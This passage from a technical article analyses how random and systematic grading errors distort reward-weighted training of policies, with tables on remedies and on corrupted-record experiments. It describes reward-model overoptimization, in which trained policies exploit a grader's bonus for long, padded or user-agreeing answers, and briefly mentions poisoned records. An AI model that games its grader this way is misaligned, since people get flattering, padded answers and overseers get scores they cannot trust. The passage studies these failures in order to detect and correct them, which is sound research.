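| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The judge alone was the worst source of rewards for every model, which fits the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Accepting rejected answers when the judge overturned the rejection lowered accuracy for three of the four models, perhaps because some of those rejections were correct. The forward correction beat the plain rule-based check by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, the correction did better for two models and slightly worse for the other two.

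The corrections may not work by removing bias. If the error rates p and q are constant, the noisy reward's average gradient is already the correct one multiplied by 1 − p − q, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average gradient. The forward correction subtracts a fixed baseline of 1 − q from the noisy reward. The backward correction, with its default baseline of the other answers' average, divides the ordinary difference from that average by 1 − p − q. Both also skip GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The gains may therefore come from the different baseline and scaling. Training with the same scaling but deliberately wrong error rates would help test this.

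Cai and colleagues ran a version of that test. With a true q of 0.2, the forward correction's results hardly changed when they gave it values from 0.1 to 0.3. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the rates, which makes its divisor smaller and its updates larger. Both findings are consistent with the scaling explanation.

In another test, the false-negative rate was either 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format, and the false-positive rate was 20%. Uncorrected training lowered the smallest Qwen model's average from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9, even though both wrongly assumed constant error rates.

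### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the mean weights of the same two answers at β = 0.5 under several remedies. Without errors, the weights would be 2.72 and 1.

| Remedy | Advantage 0.5, no error | Advantage 0, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Average of four grades | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| Exact critic | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| β = 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| β = 2 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| Cap at 20 | 2.72 | 3.62 |
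| Cap at 5 | 2.72 | 1.91 |
| Subtracting one standard error | 2.72 | 1.00 |

Averaging repeated grades of the same answer reduces the random error itself. With m independent grades, the bonus is σ²/(2βm), so keeping it below 0.1 in this example takes ten grades. This requires ten times as much grading, and it helps only if the errors are independent. A deterministic check, for example, makes the same error every time it runs. Repeated grading also doesn't reduce the error that comes from luck in an action's outcome. Reducing that error requires trying the action again.

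Fitting a critic before taking the exponential has the same averaging effect without extra grades, because a least-squares fit averages the scores of similar examples. In the bandit, this step lowers the bad arm's share at β = 0.1 from 0.73 to 0.04. But a critic that fits each score exactly reproduces the errors instead of averaging them out. For a long text unlike anything else in the record, the critic may have few similar examples whose scores it can average.

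Raising β takes no extra work and always reduces the bonus, but also the useful differences between answers. It is the best option when nobody can grade the answers again and there are too few similar examples for a critic. Capping the weights protects against outliers more than against ordinary errors. In the table, the erratic answer stays ahead with the usual cap of 20. Lowering the cap to 5 puts the better answer ahead, but would also hide real differences among very good answers.

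A lower confidence bound replaces each score with the score minus k times its standard error. With k = 1, the penalty exactly offsets the bonus in the table, but only by coincidence. The bonus grows with σ² and the penalty only with σ, so the bound overcorrects when σ is below 2kβ and undercorrects when it is above. Subtracting σ²/(2β) instead would be exact for normal errors. Both corrections require an estimate of σ for each answer, and both also penalise unusual answers whose quality is hard to judge.

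*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. It reports that a policy trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while a policy trained with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty. This suggests that pessimistic scoring can replace some of the protection of a high β, but the errors in this case are largely overestimates of unfamiliar answers, not random noise.

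### Regrading a sample

Independently grading a small random sample of answers a second time is enough to estimate the effect of random error. Half the average squared difference between the two grades estimates σ², and dividing that by 2β gives the bonus. Separate estimates for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones, are useful because the error changes the ranking only if its size differs between them.

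Another version draws perhaps 100 examples with probability proportional to their weights, grades them again, and compares the new grades with the old ones. The old grades are too high on average because positive errors increase an example's weight. For normal errors, the average drop is σ²/β, twice the bonus. In the example with σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the grades would fall by 2 points on average.

The average of the new grades also estimates the true quality of the weighted training data, without the random errors in the original grades that raised those examples' weights. If it is no higher than the average grade in the whole record, the weights mostly reflect those errors, and plain imitation would do as well.

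For pass/fail checks, Cai and colleagues' appeals estimate only the false-negative rate, q. Suppose a check accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and a judge overturns 12 of 60 randomly chosen rejections. This implies about 120 false negatives among the 600 rejected answers, so q is 120/(120 + 400), or 0.23. This assumes that all 400 accepted answers are correct. With exponential weights, accepted answers need rechecking more than rejected ones, because the false-positive rate limits how strongly training can favour correct answers.

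## What systematic error in the scores does to the weights

Grading an answer twice reveals random error, but not an error the grader repeats. If a model judge adds 0.3 to the score of every long answer, both grades contain the extra 0.3, and so does the average of a thousand grades. The harm depends first on whether the baseline subtracts the extra 0.3.

### Strict and lenient raters

Subtracting the baseline cancels any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so a rater who grades all of them too high or too low by the same amount doesn't change the weights. The error doesn't cancel when two raters with different biases split the answers between them. Suppose the answers in the running example deserve their grades of 3, 5, 6 and 10. Rater A is accurate and grades a₁ and a₄. Rater B is three points too lenient and grades a₂ and a₃, which therefore get 8 and 9. The table shows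 each answer's share of the weight at β = 2.

| Grades and baseline | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Average deserved grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved grades, one baseline | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 9.07 |
| Recorded grades, one baseline | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 7.77 |
| Recorded grades, one baseline per rater | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 8.72 |

Comparing each rater's grades only with that rater's own average removes B's leniency, but it also removes a real difference in quality, because the answers A graded deserve 6.5 on average and those B graded only 5.5. The error is larger when one rater grades all the good answers. If B had graded a₁ and a₂, and A had graded a₃ and a₄, the separate baselines would give a₂ an advantage of +1 and a₃ an advantage of −2. a₂ would then have 4.5 times the weight of a₃, even though a₃ is the better answer. Per-rater baselines are safe only if the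 raters see comparable answers, which random assignment ensures in a large record.

If each prompt has only one answer, V(s) averages over whichever raters graded similar prompts, so a rater who is c points too lenient multiplies the weights of the answers they grade by exp(c/β). If raters are assigned at random, this leniency acts like random error, because every kind of answer is equally likely to go to the lenient rater. It becomes a bias when the assignment depends on the answer, for example when specialists grade the technical answers and mark them more strictly.

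A more reliable way to measure leniency is to have two raters grade some of the same answers and average the difference. If the random error in each grade has a standard deviation of 1, 50 shared answers are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.2. That is accurate enough at β = 2, but at β = 0.1 an error of 0.2 changes the weights by a factor of 7.4.

### Biases attached to the answer

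The baseline can't remove a bonus that only some of the answers to a prompt receive. If the grader adds b to long answers, the odds of a long answer against a short one become

π*(long)/π*(short) = μ(long)/μ(short) · exp((r_long − r_short)/β) · exp(b/β)

where r is the deserved grade. The last factor doesn't depend on the size of the record. Collecting more data only makes the policy fit the wrong target more exactly.

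The next table gives this factor for b = 0.3. It also shows how common long answers become if a third of the recorded answers are long and they are no better than the short ones.

| β | Factor on the odds | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 91% |

Raising the temperature β reduces the bias's effect on the weights, but it reduces the effect of real differences in quality in the same proportion. If long answers get a bonus of 0.3, a long answer outweighs a short one that deserves up to 0.3 more, whatever the temperature. But with random error, a high enough temperature puts the better answer ahead again.

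A bias can also grow with a feature of the answer, such as its length. Suppose the lengths of the recorded answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the grader adds k points per word. If length is unrelated to quality, the weights raise the average length by ks²/β. With s = 100 words, k = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the average length rises by 100 words.

When scores come from pairwise comparisons, a preference that looks mild can have a large effect on the weights. If judges prefer a padded version of an answer to the original 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Training at β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so the padded version gets about 58 times the weight of the original. The same calculation applies to a judge that prefers headings and lists, or answers that agree with the user's stated opinion. The baseline doesn't remove the bonus for agreement either,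 because some answers to a prompt may agree with the user while others don't.

### Answers that nobody graded

Many records contain grades only for the answers that an earlier system chose to show. Training on the graded answers alone changes the target to

μ(a|s) · P(graded|s,a) · exp(A/β)

divided by a constant. If one kind of answer gets a grade 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, the first kind starts with four times the odds it should have. Dividing each weight by the probability of getting a grade corrects this, but someone has to know or estimate that probability. The correction also produces very large weights when the probability is small, and it can do nothing for answers that the system never showed.

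Letting users choose whether to rate an answer can also distort the grades. Suppose 70% of users are happy with a short answer and 50% with a long one. Happy users rate an answer 5% of the time. Unhappy users rate the short answer 20% of the time, but most of those who dislike the long one leave before rating it, so only 5% of them do. The recorded approval is 37% for the short answer and 50% for the long one. If a critic learns these averages exactly, the weights at β = 0.1 favour the long answer by a factor of 3.7, whereas complete ratings would favour the short one by a factor of 7.4. Counting missing ratings as zeros would cause a different error, because the policy would learn to avoid answers that people seldom rate.

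### Critics that overrate rare actions

A critic learns the value of a rarely tried action from few examples. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average of four returns is typically off by 0.5 and the average of 100 by 0.1. At β = 0.25, an overestimate of the typical size multiplies the weight by 7.4 for an action tried four times and by 1.5 for one tried 100 times. The error comes from chance, but it affects every example of the action, and a new critic trained on the same data would have the same error.

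Methods that train the critic toward the highest estimates, as Q-learning does, make this worse. In *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) address the problem for agents that keep collecting experience. They subtract a random penalty proportional to the critic's uncertainty. They also give uncertain examples less weight when training the critic, because large prediction errors are often noise that the critic should not fit.

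Too large a penalty can reverse the order of two actions, but the paper's numerical example of this doesn't show a reversal. The true values are 1 and 2, the critic's errors are +0.01 and +0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. The adjusted values are 1 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks first, and its penalty would have to exceed 1.1 to change that. In weighted imitation, though, a larger penalty on the better action reduces its relative weight even when the order stays the same. At β = 0.5, the penalties here cut the ratio of the better action's weight to the other's from 8.8 to 3.3.

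### Repeated rounds and reward-model exploitation

If the trained policy writes the next batch of answers and the same grader scores them, the bias compounds. After n rounds, a bonus of b for long answers multiplies their odds by exp(nb/β). At β = 1, a bonus of 0.3 raises the share of long answers from 33% to 40% after one round and to 91% after ten. The bonus counts twice within a single round if training resamples the examples and then also weights them, as in Hu's method.

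Real differences in quality also compound, so extra rounds improve the policy as long as those differences outweigh the bias. Suppose readers like 500-word answers best, the recorded answers average 300 words, and the grader rewards length, so that each round adds 100 words to the average. Quality improves for two rounds, returns to its starting level after four, and then keeps falling while the recorded grades keep rising.

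Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the smaller reward models were trained on more data, the policy could move further before the large model's score fell. The same cause may explain the collapse in school mathematics that Feng and colleagues measured in a Llama model after training on a single reward model's scores.

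One round of weighting on a fixed record is much weaker optimisation than training a policy on answers it generates itself. On the running example's prompt, the policy's divergence from the record can't exceed log 4, or 1.39, and at worst the policy copies the most overrated of the four answers. A policy that generates its own answers can find new ones that the reward model overrates more. A fixed record protects less if it came from a model already trained against the same reward model, since the data then includes answers that exploit its errors.

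Keeping the original reference policy in the target also stops the compounding. If every round uses the target π_ref · exp(r/β), with π_ref and β fixed, the factor stays at exp(b/β) regardless of the number of rounds.

### Experiments with corrupted records

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran the main study of damaged records, *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They altered 30% of the steps in D4RL data from three simulated robots and tested the trained policies in the undamaged simulator. In one reward test, they replaced the rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because the methods tolerated smaller random changes. In the other, they reversed the sign of the rewards. They also added random noise to the states, the actions or the recorded next states.

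The scores in the table are averages over the three robots. EDAC trains many critics and uses the lowest estimate, and CQL lowers its estimates for actions that are not in the dataset. IQL is implicit Q-learning, with weights computed at β = 1/3, and RIQL is the paper's repaired version of IQL.

| Corrupted part | Plain imitation | EDAC | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, random | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
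| Rewards, sign reversed | 23.8 | 39.6 | 38.3 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states, random | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| States, random | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Actions, random | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |

IQL held up well when rewards were wrong but poorly when next states were wrong. Yang and colleagues traced its resilience to weighted imitation. When they kept IQL's critic but trained the policy to follow the critic's gradient, the score under mixed corruption fell almost to zero, while removing the expectile lowered it much less.

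However, the two reward tests provide little evidence about bias, because they corrupted rewards at random steps. Replacing 30% of the rewards with random ones that average zero leaves an action's average recorded reward at 70% of its true reward. Reversing 30% of the signs leaves 0.7 − 0.3, or 40%. A critic that averages over similar steps therefore still ranks the actions correctly, and the policy trains as if β were 1.4 or 2.5 times larger, respectively.

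A harsher test by the same team supports this reading. Multiplying 30% of the rewards by −2 cuts the average reward to 10% of its original value (0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1). IQL's scores on the two robots tested fell from 73.5 to 22.9 and from 57.3 to 24.7, not far above plain imitation's 16.0 and 19.5.

RIQL changes IQL by putting the states on a common scale, fitting Q with the Huber loss, and replacing the smaller of two Q estimates with a low quantile of three or five. The Huber loss contributed most when all parts of the record were corrupted. It limits the influence of extreme targets, which are common when next states are corrupted. It may also explain why RIQL still scored 81.1 on one of the two robots in the harsher test, though it scored only 35.5 on the other. The loss behaves partly like a median, and a minority of wrong values has little effect on a median. A median gives no protection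 against a judge that overrates every long answer, because the wrong grades are then the majority for those answers.

Part of RIQL's lead also comes from tuning. Yang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each robot and kind of corruption, but used the same temperature and expectile for IQL throughout.

They also prove a bound on the return that IQL loses through corruption. With the temperature written in, the term for wrong rewards is

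(2R/(1−γ)²) · √(2Mz/β)

where R is the largest reward, z is the average size of the reward error per example, and M measures how poorly the record covers the actions that the ideal policies take (1 at best). The term vanishes in a large record only if z does. A bias that affects a fixed share of the examples keeps z constant, so more data doesn't help. The bound is also loose. For single answers graded from 0 to 1, with an error of 0.1 in 30% of the grades, it is at least 0.49 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is at least 1.55, more than the whole scale.

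*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later found that RIQL's advantage depends on having plenty of data. On nine small datasets with random rewards, RIQL averaged 34.7, less than plain imitation's 38.9. A decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from the desired return and recent history, scored 50.9. The paper's modified version of it scored 63.5. This version gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly, and replaces extreme outliers with its own predictions.

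*ADG* (2025) repairs the data before training, using one diffusion model to detect corrupted steps and another to reconstruct them. When states, actions and rewards all had random errors, this raised IQL's average from 19.0 to 34.0 and RIQL's from 22.9 to 37.0. The paper doesn't test wrong rewards alone. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) instead changes the optimiser for V to favour solutions where small parameter changes have little effect. Under random corruption of the states, alone or with actions and rewards, this raised IQL from 34.5 to 44.4 and RIQL from 34.0 to 39.5. Without the new optimiser, RIQL was no better than IQL. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends this kind of corruption to data a policy collects during later fine-tuning.

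Methods that fix scores by looking for outliers are unlikely to correct a consistent bias. A model can learn to predict a bonus for length as easily as any other pattern in the grades, so the biased grades don't stand out.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing bias by replacing every reward with zero, a random value or its negative. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, using either these wrong rewards or the true ones. On some datasets, the wrong rewards hardly mattered. For example, recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, so the longest recordings are also the best. Many offline methods avoid unfamiliar states, and this keeps the robot upright whatever the rewards are. Expert data gives similar protection, because a policy that stays close to it acts well.

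The protection mostly disappeared on data from many different policies, where a method can stay close to the data and still behave well or badly. IQL was less sensitive to wrong rewards than CQL, which failed almost completely on the walking robot. Li and colleagues conclude that a good score on a standard benchmark doesn't prove that a method used the rewards.

With single graded answers, only the quality of the recorded answers limits the harm from wrong grades. If all the grades in the running example were zero, the policy would imitate the four answers equally, and its answers would deserve an average grade of 6. If the grades were negated, with β = 2, that average would be 4.0.

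### Correcting a known bias

When the suspect feature is known, its effect can be estimated by regressing the grades on it and then subtracted. But if the feature is correlated with real quality, this also removes differences that the grades should reflect. Suppose long answers deserve 0.2 more than short ones and the judge's bias adds another 0.3. The fitted effect is 0.5, so subtracting it removes the deserved 0.2 along with the bias. At β = 0.1, the odds of a long answer are then about a seventh of what they should be.

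Regressing the disagreement between the judge and a trusted grader on the feature works better. The real difference in quality appears in both grades and cancels, leaving only the judge's bonus. But a precise estimate takes many answers. If the disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.5, then 200 answers, half of them long, give the bonus to within about 0.07. At β = 0.1, an error of that size still changes the odds by a factor of 2. Reducing that factor to 1.1 would take about 11,000 answers, so raising β is often easier.

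The trusted grader should differ in kind from the usual one. If both are language models, they may share a bias toward long answers, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. Style has less effect on checks such as running the code, verifying a citation or finding out whether the user came back with the same problem. These checks have their own biases and measure only part of what makes an answer good.

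Uncertainty penalties can help when an action's value is poorly known, because the estimates from an ensemble of critics differ for that action. But if all the critics were trained on grades with the same length bonus, their estimates are inflated in the same way, so they differ little and the penalty stays small.

### Checks before and after training

The logarithm of an uncapped weight is A/β, so a plot of log-weights against answer length shows how the grades vary with length. Multiplying the slope by β gives the change in grade points per extra word. A slope alone doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may really be better. If they are, a trusted grader's scores for a sample of the same answers should have a similar slope.

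Averages of the log-weights by rater are easier to interpret. If raters received their answers at random, large differences between their averages can come only from how they grade. Adding up the weight by data source is also useful. If one model wrote 10% of the answers and has 60% of the weight, either its answers are much better or the judge favours its style, and reading a few dozen of them usually helps to tell which. These plots are most informative in the first round, because after several rounds there may be almost no short answers left to compare.

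Regrading a sample, as for random error, also detects bias if a trusted grader gives the new grades. The weighted average of the new grades should be clearly higher than their plain average. With a sample of 300 answers and an effective fraction of 10%, the weighted average effectively depends on only about 30 answers, so it is better to draw half of the sample at random and half in proportion to the weights.

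Some methods also use trusted data in training. *dataRLsec* (2026) describes behaviour cloning that reweights a possibly poisoned record by comparing it with a few clean runs. The paper acknowledges that such runs may not exist in every field, and that the method works only if they are reliable and representative. A trusted set of short, easy answers, for instance, can't show how a judge scores long, difficult ones.

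Li and colleagues' experiments suggest another test, training a second policy on deliberately wrong grades. Shuffling the grades among the answers to each prompt keeps their spread but breaks their connection with quality. If the second policy does as well as the one trained on the real grades, the real grades contributed nothing and the result came from the recorded answers.
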